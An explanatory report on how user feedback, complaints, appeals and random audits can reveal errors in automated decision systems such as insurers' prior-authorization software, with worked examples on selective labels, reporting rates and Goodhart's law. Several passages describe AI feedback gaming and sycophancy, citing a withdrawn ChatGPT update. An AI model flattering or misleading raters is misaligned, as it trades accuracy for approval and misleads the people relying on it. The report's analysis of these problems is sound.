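# Using user feedback and complaints to improve the objectives of automated decision systems

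## Decision systems, their objectives and the feedback users give

A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people or content. Insurers use them to approve payment for treatment, and social media companies use them to rank and remove posts. A chatbot that answers medical questions also counts, because it determines what a person reads. Each system has an objective function, a quantity chosen by its designers that the software makes as large or as small as it can. To choose it, designers must judge what counts as a good decision and how bad each kind of mistake is, and they sometimes judge wrongly. Ratings, comments, complaints and appeals can show them where they went wrong, although users report what displeases them, and that is not always a mistake.

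### How an insurer's system decides

US health insurers require doctors to ask permission before the insurer will pay for many scans, drugs and operations. This is called prior authorization. In 2024, insurers made nearly 53 million of these decisions in Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*). *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), also from KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that 84% of the insurers that answered a regulators' survey use AI or machine learning for a range of tasks that includes prior authorization.

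The software takes the diagnosis, procedure and patient history from the doctor's office and gives the request a score, which is the estimated chance that it is valid. In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described such a system at EviCore, a company that reviews requests for insurers covering about 100 million people. EviCore's algorithm can approve a request by itself but cannot refuse one. Requests that score below a threshold go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final denial. Former employees gave 75% and 95% as examples of thresholds the company might set. A request that scores 80% is approved automatically if the threshold is 75%, but if the threshold is 95% it goes to a reviewer and may be denied.

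Others also treat denials differently from approvals. KFF notes that federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity. In Becker's Payer Issues' *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers*, an Optum doctor said, "We do not and will not automate denials." Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, reported that the insurer Humana and a Louisiana-based hospital system are testing AI that largely automates the request process.

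A correct decision is the one that the governing rules and the full facts support, whether or not the patient likes it. The software and its reviewers can therefore err in two directions: they can approve a request that the rules do not support, or refuse one that the rules do support. A simple objective function puts a cost on each error and adds up the total, which the insurer wants to keep small:

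total cost = (cost of a wrong approval × number of wrong approvals) + (cost of a wrong refusal × number of wrong refusals)

The cost assigned to each type of error can determine which system is better, as an invented example shows. System A makes 100 wrong approvals and 10 wrong refusals, while System B makes 20 wrong approvals and 40 wrong refusals. If a wrong approval costs $1,000 and a wrong refusal $4,000, A's errors cost $140,000 and B's cost $180,000, so A is better. If a wrong refusal also costs $1,000, the totals become $110,000 and $60,000, so B is better, though neither system's decisions have changed. The costs also determine the best score threshold for automatic approval, which falls as the cost of a wrong refusal rises.

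A decision system can serve a financial goal that nobody wrote into its software. ProPublica found that some of EviCore's contracts pay the company more when medical spending falls. Former employees said the company sometimes sent more requests to review when it needed to show savings. Cigna, which owns EviCore, replied that the teams that develop algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers.

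Even a well-intentioned insurer has trouble counting its errors, because nobody knows at the moment of decision which requests are valid. Designers therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. A model trained on an insurer's record of approvals, for example, predicts what past reviewers would have decided, including their mistakes. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. They greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose care often cost less because they had less access to it. The insurer's record is also incomplete, because an insurer that refuses a scan may never learn what the scan would have shown. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which the right answer is known only for some cases, and earlier decisions or people's own choices determine which.

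An AI assistant also has an objective, though it takes a different form. In ChatGPT's training, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights play the same role as the insurer's error costs. Developers often produce such a signal by training a separate model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. They then use its scores to train the assistant.

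### Five kinds of feedback

Ratings are the simplest kind of feedback: a thumb up or down, or a number of stars, given moments after seeing a result. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 40 inspected products with AI features asked for feedback, most commonly through thumbs. A rating takes almost no effort and is easy to count, but it shows little beyond whether the user was pleased. When the researchers tested designs with 13 eBay users, participants disagreed on whether a thumb judged the text just generated or the whole feature. Some who had a serious problem to report, such as harmful content, ignored the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. Few people rate at all. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in about 40,000 conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. Companies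 combine ratings with surveys and behaviour into measured satisfaction, meaning how pleased users appear to be from the company's records.

The same users can name the fault in written comments, either in a feedback box or in the conversation itself. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) distinguishes, for example, a user reply that only points out an error from one that also supplies the correction. The difference matters to whoever has to repair the system, and so does how widely the comment applies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan. The objection is useful for serving this user but misleading as a general lesson about pasta recipes. The researchers used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified 47.9% as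 applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

Comments also need sorting by the response they call for. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) points out that a feature request belongs with the product planners, while unexpected behaviour may need a technical investigation. Writing a report also takes effort. "I have to think a lot to formulate an issue report," one tester remarked in *FeedAIde* (2026), a study of a tool that helps app users report problems. Choosing from a list of preset reasons is easier, but the list also steers what users report. Frik and colleagues found that the lists they studied always covered the quality of the output but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content.

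A complaint is an allegation, not yet judged, that something went wrong. A patient, a relative, a doctor or an employer who buys the plan can make one, often weeks after the event. CMS's *Grievances*, guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare, gives patients 60 days to file and the plan normally 30 days to respond. The official definition covers any "expression of dissatisfaction" with how a plan operates or behaves, including long waits and rude staff, but excludes disputes over coverage decisions, which have a separate procedure. In ordinary use, "complaint" covers those disputes too. Complaints can raise problems that no designer thought to measure, but they cannot establish that the complainant is right or how many others had the same problem and didn't report it. The number of unreported cases depends on the reporting rate, which is the share of affected people who complain or appeal.

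An appeal is a formal request to review a decision, and it ends in a ruling. Under CMS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, the patient, a representative or the patient's physician has 65 days to appeal a denial. For treatment not yet given, the plan must normally decide within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent. If it upholds any part of its denial, it must send the file to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. The 2007 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations lists possible further stages: hearings before administrative law judges, a Medicare Appeals Council and the courts.

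Appeal outcomes are the one kind of feedback in which somebody has checked the user's case against the rules. They are usually summarized by the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes. This rate covers only appealed decisions, and patients do not appeal approvals, so it misses wrong approvals. A reviewer may also reverse a decision because of new paperwork. EviCore told ProPublica that the most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information. If the doctor supplies it on appeal and the reviewer reverses the denial, the denial was wrong given the full facts but may have been reasonable given the original file. To learn about decisions that nobody contests, an insurer needs experts to audit a random sample of decisions.

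Behaviour is what people do with a result, such as keeping it, undoing it, asking again or giving up. Users rarely mean it as feedback, but they produce it continuously and in large amounts. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones in the conversations that yielded 65 dislikes. Behaviour is hard to interpret, however. For example, someone who shares an answer may admire it or want to complain about it. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a tool that comments on research papers and lets users mark a comment as "resolved". Users did so for 24% of the comments they had voted up and 41% of those they had voted down, which suggests that many used the button to dismiss bad comments.

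Behaviour is also hard to interpret in insurance. In 2019 EviCore showed Vermont's Medicaid program, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, that requests for heart scans had fallen by 38% in little more than a year. An EviCore executive took drops like this to mean that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is watching. Doctors told ProPublica that their colleagues give up on legitimate requests because the fight is too hard, which would also lower the count.

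### Three uses of the same complaint

In a hypothetical case, a doctor requests an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. The patient's health plan requires six weeks of physiotherapy first. The patient has completed them, but the doctor does not mention this in the letter. The software gives the request a low score, and a reviewer denies it. The patient appeals with the physiotherapist's notes, and the plan reverses its decision.

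The plan can correct the single case by paying for the scan, but the software stays the same and will give the next letter like this one the same low score. Much complaint handling only corrects single cases. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the example of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond, and the emphasis is on resolving that incident. They argue that one bad experience doesn't necessarily point to a fault in the system, but many similar reports may.

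Alternatively, the plan can correct the training data by changing the label on this request from "invalid" to "valid" and retraining the model. Given enough such corrections, the model will score similar letters higher, but the error costs will stay the same. Even if the ruling is right, the model can learn the wrong rule from it. The original letter didn't mention physiotherapy, so a model trained only on the letter and the new label may learn to approve requests for patients who never had any.

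Changing the objective goes further, because it means deciding that the objective was wrong. Suppose the plan finds hundreds of similar reversals and learns that the patients waited weeks in pain. It could raise the penalty for a wrong refusal or add a penalty for every day a patient waits. It could also add a constraint, which the system must respect regardless of the effect on the total, such as never denying a request until someone has asked the doctor for the missing notes. Or it could redefine success, so that the model predicts whether the rules support a request instead of whether past reviewers approved it. One reversal doesn't justify any of these changes. It shows only that the system refused one valid request, and even a system with sensible error penalties will refuse some.

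EviCore's practice shows that complaints can be only loosely connected to a system's objectives. ProPublica reported that when doctors or employers complain about high rejection rates, insurers can ask EviCore to be less strict, and the company adjusts its algorithm to approve more requests. But a complaint about the number of refusals does not identify which ones were wrong, so the adjustment may lead to the approval of more valid requests, more invalid ones, or both.

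### Pleased users, correct decisions and rulings

Satisfaction with a decision depends partly on outcome favourability, meaning whether the decision went the person's way. A patient may be delighted when an insurer approves a needless scan and furious when it rightly refuses one. An insurer that aimed only to please patients could therefore achieve that by approving every request.

With AI assistants, a gap between user ratings and actual performance can be harder to notice. Feedback gaming means raising ratings by influencing or misleading the rater instead of doing the task better. A familiar form is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had made the model more sycophantic, although the users who tried it before launch had seemed to like it.

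Correct decisions are the better target, but someone has to judge which decisions are correct, and experts disagree. EviCore twice refused a heart catheterization, which examines the arteries from inside, for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man who died of cardiac arrest in March 2022. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about the case. Three thought the procedure was appropriate, and the fourth would have chosen the stress test that EviCore later approved.

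A complaint alleges an error, whereas a ruling decides whether there was one. They are easy to confuse because both begin with a dissatisfied person. If 500 patients complain that an insurer wrongly denied them coverage, the insurer has 500 allegations. If reviewers then examine all 500 denials and reverse 200, it has 200 findings of error and 300 findings that the denial was right. A model that treated every complaint as a proven error would learn to approve whatever people complain about being denied. Rulings can also be wrong, and in Medicare Advantage the plan that issued the denial makes the first one.

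There are several kinds of evidence on how well this works. A mathematical proof shows what follows from a model's assumptions, and its value to a real insurer depends on whether those assumptions hold there. An engineering demonstration shows that a method works on the data its builders tried. In a training experiment, researchers change the reward and observe what the model does, which can establish cause but not how often the same thing happens in commercial products. Studies of people show how they judge decisions and advice, usually with less at stake than in real life. Records from deployed systems and appeal bodies cover real cases, but mostly those that somebody chose to report, and they seldom establish cause.

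## What complaints and appeals can reveal about errors

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests in a month. Patients appeal 100 of the denials, and reviewers overturn 80. This 80% overturn rate applies only to the appealed denials, because nobody has checked the other 900. Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. If the other 900 were all right, 80 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 8%. If they were all wrong, the total would be 980, or 98%. The true share could be anywhere in this range, and further study of the 100 appeals will not narrow it.

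In general, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *v* of their appeals:

lowest possible share of wrongful denials = a × v

highest possible share of wrongful denials = a × v + (1 − a)

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate moves the range up but doesn't narrow it. Even if patients appealed half of all denials and won 80% of those appeals, the share of wrongful denials could be anything from 40% to 90%.

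Narrowing the range without checking more cases requires an assumption about the people who did not appeal. The legal economist Shavell (2010) gives a reason to think their denials were less often wrong. People who lose a case tend to know something about whether the decision was mistaken, so letting them start appeals directs reviewers to the decisions more likely to be wrong. If the 900 unappealed denials were wrong no more often than the 100 that patients appealed, at most 720 of them were wrong, and the upper limit falls from 98% to 80%. The assumption fails if the people with the best cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

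Legal scholars have argued over a similar problem since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein pointed out that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If a case sits on the legal boundary, a modest difference in how the two sides read the facts can lead the plaintiff to expect a 50% chance of winning while the defendant puts it at 16%. They disagree too much to settle, so they go to court. Far from the boundary, the same difference produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and they settle. Courts therefore see mostly close cases, and plaintiffs might win about half of them whatever the legal standard. Evidence largely confirms that tried cases are unrepresentative but only modestly supports the 50% prediction. The model applies only partly to insurance appeals, because patients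 can drop a case without the insurer's agreement. Even so, an overturn rate near 50% could mean that patients contest only the borderline denials.

### When an overturn marks an error

The lower limit of 8% counts every overturn as an error, including those that rest on new paperwork. Suppose 30 of the 80 overturns are of that kind. If a denial is an error whenever the full facts supported approval, the lower limit stays at 8%. If the insurer wants to know how often its software and staff misread the file they had, only the other 50 overturns count, and the range becomes 5% to 95%. By that second measure, the lower limit would be zero if all 80 rested on new paperwork. A patient may also have become sicker since the denial, so an approval a month later doesn't necessarily mean the denial was wrong when it was made.

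New evidence can account for a large share of reversals. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration reviewed its administrative law judges, who hear appeals from people refused disability benefits. The judges allowed 46% of the claims, but this fell to 31% when the agency removed everything added to the files after the earlier decision. By these figures, about a third of the successful appeals depended on the added evidence.

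Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied appeals by sellers on a large e-commerce platform, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals that a first reviewer has rejected. The second reviewer often reached a different result by doing extra checks, such as looking up a supplier or validating an invoice, rather than by reasoning better about the same documents. A model trained on overturned decisions cannot learn to predict the results of these checks if it sees only the first reviewer's file. A standard language model matched the second reviewers 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the researchers recorded which checks had led to which conclusions and let the system ask for missing information, and to 95.8% when the system could also look up similar past cases. All three figures measure agreement with the second reviewer, who might also be wrong.

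Insurance appeals have the same weakness. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of texts for training and testing software on coverage disputes, uses the decisions of outside companies that review appeals as a stand-in for unbiased judgment, but warns that these reviewers can be biased or mistaken. Their errors can make the number of overturned denials higher or lower than the number of wrongful ones. If reviewers catch 90% of wrongful denials and mistakenly reverse 20% of rightful ones, then 80 overturns in 100 appeals imply about 86 wrongful denials. If they catch every wrongful denial but also reverse half of the rightful ones, the same 80 overturns imply only 60.

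### Selective labels and one-sided appeals

The 900 unexamined denials are an example of selective labels. Bail is the textbook case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of people in the US live in places that use risk assessment tools to inform judges' decisions about release before trial. These tools predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. A defendant in jail can hardly do either, so the records contain an outcome only for people whom judges released. Medicine has the same gap, because a test result exists only if a doctor ordered the test, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) points out.

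Appeals pass through two filters of this kind, the insurer's denial and the patient's choice to appeal. A model that learns from the remaining cases can go badly wrong, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example. Its model has one adjustable weight and accepts only one type of case, all of which turn out well. The model never receives an outcome for the type it rejects, so the data contain no counterexample and retraining pushes the weight straight to the largest value the designers allow.

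Training a model on appeals tends to make it too lenient. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 1,000 denials were wrong. Of the 100 patients wrongly denied, 80 appeal and win, and of the 900 rightly denied, 20 appeal and lose. This gives the 100 appeals and 80 overturns described at the start. Suppose also that nothing in the original requests distinguishes the valid ones from the rest. A model trained only on the appeals will estimate that 80% of such requests are valid, when only 10% are, and will approve them all.

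The result is 900 wrong approvals instead of 100 wrong refusals. If a wrong approval costs $1,000 and a wrong refusal costs $4,000, the cost of errors rises from $400,000 to $900,000. Further appeals won't correct the mistake, because patients don't contest approvals.

Trying to avoid overturns can also make decisions worse. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, modelled a trial judge who has no preference between the parties but dislikes being reversed. Only the loser appeals, and a loser who puts more work into the appeal is more likely to find a mistake that the higher court will recognise. Ruling against the party with more resources is therefore more likely to lead to reversal. If the judge minds reversal enough, the rulings favour the richer side. The imbalance the model assumes is common. In US federal civil rights cases filed in 2016, 26% had a plaintiff without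 a lawyer and only 2% had a defendant without one.

An insurer could add a penalty for overturned denials to its software's objective function. The software could reduce the penalty as intended, by denying fewer valid requests. It could also do so by approving whatever comes from hospitals with a large appeals staff and continuing to refuse patients who never appeal, so a lower total penalty would not show which had happened.

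### Comparing groups by their share of reports

Complaints are harder to use than appeals because nobody has ruled on them, but many together can expose a pattern that no single complainant could see. Dai and colleagues, who criticised complaint systems that settle one incident at a time, call their alternative aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action the administrator has planned. The administrator can be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it or an outsider. For example, a hospital could collect clinicians' reports about software that writes up medical appointments, find that it tends to make mistakes with drugs taken on a schedule, and warn the clinicians and the developer.

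A standing system for reports can catch problems that would otherwise go unnoticed. Complaints on social media alerted OpenAI to ChatGPT's sycophantic update, but that fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny posts. A failure that affects a few patients with an unusual condition is unlikely to spread that way. Even with many reports, the administrator cannot tell how common a problem is without also knowing how many people used the system and for what.

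Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out what reports can establish without that knowledge. Their method tests whether a system harms some groups more than others. It requires each group's share of everyone who deals with the system, such as all loan applicants, and compares this with the group's share of reports. If a group makes up 10% of applicants but sends 17.5% of reports, it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75.

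A group may file more reports because the system harms its members more often or because they report more readily. One way to separate these explanations is to use the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of people actually harmed. The reports counted include false ones, so a group can have a high ratio because its members report more of their real grievances or because they file more false reports.

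Their central result, Proposition 3.2, uses a limit on how much this ratio differs between groups. If a group is overrepresented by at least a factor β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the population's, then

relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population.

A group's overrepresentation, which is its share of reports divided by its share of the population, equals its reporting rate divided by the population's reporting rate. Each reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. The overrepresentation therefore equals the group's relative risk multiplied by the ratio of its reports per harm to the population's. Because that ratio is at most *b*, dividing the overrepresentation by *b* gives a minimum for the relative risk.

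With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the minimum is 1.4. If the group sends at most 25% more reports per harm than average, the system must harm its members at least 40% more often than average. In a hypothetical example, 800 of a lender's 10,000 applicants suffer a harm, and the lender receives 400 reports, or 0.5 per harm. The group has 1,000 members and sends 70 of the reports. If it sends at most 0.625 reports per harm, its members must have suffered at least 112 harms, a rate of 11.2% compared with 8% for all applicants.

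The conclusion depends on *b*, which cannot be determined from the reports alone. If the group sends 75% more reports per harm, its members may suffer no more harm than anyone else. The method can also make the opposite mistake, which is just as serious. It will miss a group that suffers twice the average harm but reports harm at half the average rate, because that group will have an ordinary share of reports. The method also cannot detect a system that treats every group equally badly.

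A second result gives a group's actual rate of harm but requires stronger assumptions. Suppose that members the system didn't harm report at the average rate for the whole population, and that members it harmed report at twice that rate. If the group as a whole reports at 1.5 times the average rate, half of its members were harmed. To use this result, an administrator would have to know or guess how often harmed and unharmed people report.

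### Watching the reports as they arrive

Reports come in one at a time, and an administrator who checks the totals after each one will eventually see some group overrepresented by chance. A sequential test accounts for these repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence. Dai and colleagues tried three versions, each of which flags a group when the evidence for overrepresentation passes a threshold.

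Two of the tests count the reports from each group. After *t* reports in total, a group that is overrepresented by a factor of exactly β should have sent about *t* × β × its share of the population. Both tests flag a group if its count exceeds that number by a margin that grows roughly with the square root of *t*. The strict test uses a margin wide enough to limit false alarms at any point. The approximate test uses a narrower margin, and its limit on false alarms is guaranteed only when there are many reports.

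The third version works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from the group. Suppose the group would send 20% of reports if it were overrepresented by exactly β. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 when a report comes from the group and by 0.9 when it doesn't. At a true share of 20%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler expects no profit. At 40%, the money tends to grow and reaches $290 after about 80 reports. A gambler with no advantage has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching that amount. If the test flags a group when the money reaches $290, the chance of wrongly flagging any of 29 groups is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. The real test follows this logic but adjusts the size of the bet as it goes.

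The researchers first ran the tests on reports to VAERS, the US database of health problems after vaccination. They selected reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccines, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They set β at 2, assuming that no group sends false reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate. The approximate count test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 reports, the betting test after 61 and the strict count test after 69. All three would have flagged the group between February 22 and March 28, 2021. With β at 3, the tests needed between 70 and 111 reports.

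Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk, so the tests found the right group, possibly from less data than studies at the time used. But the researchers knew the answer in advance and looked only at myocarditis, which doctors' case studies had already drawn attention to. An administrator watching hundreds of possible side effects would face a harder task. The researchers also had to estimate how many vaccinated people belonged to each group by multiplying the share for each age by the share for each sex.

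Their second trial used 2019 mortgage records from three of the largest US lenders, covering 183,000 applicants in 115 groups by race, sex and age. "Harm" meant being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. Such a refusal is not necessarily wrong, since lenders also consider other things. The records contain no complaints, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal. In the second, every refused applicant reported it. In the third, those with the worst finances were the most likely to report, so most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. The table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm at a factor of 1.2, with the true relative risk of the flagged group in brackets.

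| Who reports most | Approximate count test | Betting test | Strict count test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 85 (1.62) | 638 (1.70) | 2,002 (1.67) |
| All refused applicants equally | 69 (1.59) | 519 (1.65) | 1,546 (1.60) |
| Applicants with the worst finances | 60 (1.50) | 403 (1.65) | 1,065 (1.53) |

The alarm came sooner when reports were less closely related to the harm. The betting test needed less than half as many reports as the strict count test and found groups with at least as high a risk. The approximate test was much faster but less reliable. At a factor of 1.6, with the worst-off applicants reporting most, the first group it flagged was sending too many reports, as the test is designed to detect, but its average relative risk was only 1.05, so its members were treated hardly worse than anyone else. Some groups' report-to-incidence ratio in that simulation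 was as much as 2.7 times the average, far more than a factor of 1.6 allows for.

Requiring stronger evidence also meant collecting many more reports. At a factor of 1.8, with healthy applicants reporting most, the betting test needed more than 16,000 reports on average, and the strict count test never raised an alarm within 40,000. This affects small groups most. If the system harms two groups equally, both kinds of test tend to detect the harm to the larger group first.

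### Estimating how many people stay silent

All of this would be easier if the reporting rate were known. A neighbourhood that sends the city few reports of fallen trees may have few fallen trees, or residents who seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that the number of reported incidents alone cannot distinguish between the two. Their solution uses duplicate reports. The first report establishes that the tree has fallen. From then on, every further report about the same tree is evidence of how readily people there report things. The estimate is

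reporting rate = number of further reports / total time spent waiting for them

where the waiting time for each tree starts at the first report and ends no later than the city's inspection.

For example, suppose that two neighbourhoods each report 100 fallen trees, and that the waiting times in each add up to 1,000 days. In the first, 200 further reports arrive during that time, a rate of 0.2 a day, so a fallen tree waits 5 days on average for its first report. In the second, 50 arrive, and the average wait is 20 days. If an unreported tree disappears after 10 days, residents will never report about 14% of the fallen trees in the first neighbourhood and 61% in the second. The true totals would then be about 116 and 254, although the city has recorded 100 in each.

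The researchers applied the method to 223,416 requests to New York City's parks department about street trees. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, they estimated an average wait of 2.2 days before the first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a damaged pavement or a root problem, the estimates were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens. Residents of neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates generally reported faster.

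The researchers could check their estimates against the real delays after Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on August 4, 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. The correlation was 0.88 when they averaged incidents within 30 groups, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method can therefore be used to compare types of problem and neighbourhoods, but it is a poor guide to how long a particular tree has been down.

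The method also requires people to report independently. Strangers who pass the same fallen tree more or less do this, but Liu and colleagues note that the method does not easily handle private problems such as bedbugs in a flat, where the few people who know about them probably talk to each other. A denied scan is also private. Usually only the patient, the family and the doctor know of it, and one of them files a single appeal. The method works better for a harmful post seen by thousands of people, unless some of them organise a campaign to report it.

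### Random audits and reweighting

For private decisions, the most direct remedy is to check a sample of the cases that nobody contested. Suppose the insurer draws 100 of its 900 unappealed denials at random, and experts find that 20 were wrong. Then about 180 of the 900 were probably wrong. Adding the 80 overturned on appeal gives about 260 wrongful denials, or 26% of all denials. Allowing for sampling error, the plausible range is roughly 19% to 33%, which is about 14 percentage points wide, compared with 90 before the extra reviews.

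The same calculation works as inverse-probability weighting, in which each reviewed case counts as one divided by its chance of review. Reviewers examined every appeal, so an overturn counts once. An unappealed denial had a 1 in 9 chance of review, so each error among them counts nine times:

(80 × 1) + (20 × 9) = 260

The weights let an insurer audit some kinds of case, such as expensive operations, more heavily and still get the right total. They also let it include approvals. If the insurer approved 4,000 requests that month and experts find 10 mistakes in a random 200, each mistake counts 20 times, for about 200 wrong approvals. The insurer can now estimate both errors in its objective function, which it could not do from appeals.

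Measuring how common errors are requires a random sample of all decisions. In 1980 the US Congress, worried that disability judges were approving too many claims, required the Social Security Administration to review their decisions on its own initiative, according to GAO's *Results of Required Reviews of Administrative Law Judge Decisions*. The reviews checked approvals that no claimant would have appealed. But the agency took its sample, about 7.5% of the judges' disability insurance approvals, from the judges and offices that approved most often. That is a reasonable way to look for mistakes, but it cannot measure how common they are overall, because approvals by other judges had no chance of selection and weighting the sample cannot make up for missing cases.

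An insurer without an audit might try to estimate wrongful denials by weighting the appeals. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 denials went to patients whose doctors have staff to handle appeals. These patients appealed 80 times and won 70. The other 600 patients appealed 20 times and won 10. Each appeal in the first group stands for 5 denials and each in the second for 30, so the estimate is (70 × 5) + (10 × 30) = 650 wrongful denials. That is 65%, lower than the raw overturn rate of 80% but far above the 26% that the audit found. The estimate is still too high because the weights correct only for the difference between the two groups, and within each group people with good cases were more likely to appeal.

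This kind of weighting works only if people who appeal and people who don't were wrongly denied equally often, when their records look the same. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the general conditions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what it would have been, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. The first condition fails when someone acts on information that the records lack, such as a judge's impression of a defendant in court or a patient's knowledge that the physiotherapy took place. The analyst may then have to report a range instead of a single estimate.

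The second fails when experts always decide a certain kind of case the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from the experts' decisions in just those cases. They tested this on calls to a child abuse hotline, where an existing model predicted whether the authorities would eventually remove a child from home. Call workers consistently treated some cases as high-risk that the model did not, and adding their judgments improved precision on those cases. The method assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may share a prejudice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule this out.

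Audits also rest on expert judgment. An auditor who reads only the original file will miss the same doctor's notes that the first reviewer missed, so auditors have to request them. Sometimes the missing fact could never be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. The study uses ordinary accuracy measures where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses where it isn't.

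Expert reviews are also expensive, so it matters which cases the experts see. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a way to choose them for systems whose worst errors matter most. It calculates how low or high the average loss in the worst cases could be, given the available outcomes, then ranks further outcomes by how much each would narrow that range relative to its cost. For the insurer in the example, experts should probably start with unappealed denials of urgent and costly treatment, as long as every other kind of denial still has some chance of being selected.

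## Why higher satisfaction can come with fewer correct decisions

Because ratings are so much cheaper than expert audits, an insurer might skip the experts and train its software to raise measured satisfaction, on the assumption that people like good decisions. But a rating mixes several things together. A simple model is

rating = b + (c × correct) + (f × favourable) + noise

where *correct* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *favourable* is 1 if it went the person's way and 0 if it didn't. The weights *c* and *f* measure how much each of these matters to the person, and *b* is the average rating of a decision that was neither. Noise covers everything else, such as the person's mood. With enough ratings the noise averages out, but the effect of favourability remains, however many people respond.

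Suppose that 100 people file claims and 70 of the claims are valid. Policy A approves 66 valid claims and 3 invalid ones, and correctly denies 27, so 93 of its decisions are correct. Policy B approves every claim, so only 70 are correct. Suppose also that 90% of people are satisfied when their claims are approved and 20% are satisfied when their claims are denied. Satisfaction is then 68.3% under A and 90% under B. An insurer that chose the policy with higher satisfaction would switch from A to B and make 30 mistakes instead of 7.

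These percentages assume that claimants care only about getting paid. If they also care about correctness, A can get the higher average rating, but only if correctness counts for more than 31/23 (about 1.35) times as much as favourability, because B makes 31 more favourable decisions and A makes 23 more correct ones. People with invalid claims would then have to prefer a refusal to the money.

With the error costs used earlier, $1,000 for a wrong approval and $4,000 for a wrong refusal, A's mistakes cost $19,000 and B's cost $30,000. B would be the better policy if a wrong refusal cost more than $6,750, but the satisfaction figures don't help determine whether it does. They also exclude the people who pay for the 30 wrong approvals, mostly other policyholders, because nobody asks them to rate the decisions. If there are 1,000 of them, each pays $30 more in premiums, probably without noticing.

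### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and an insurer could run into all of them.

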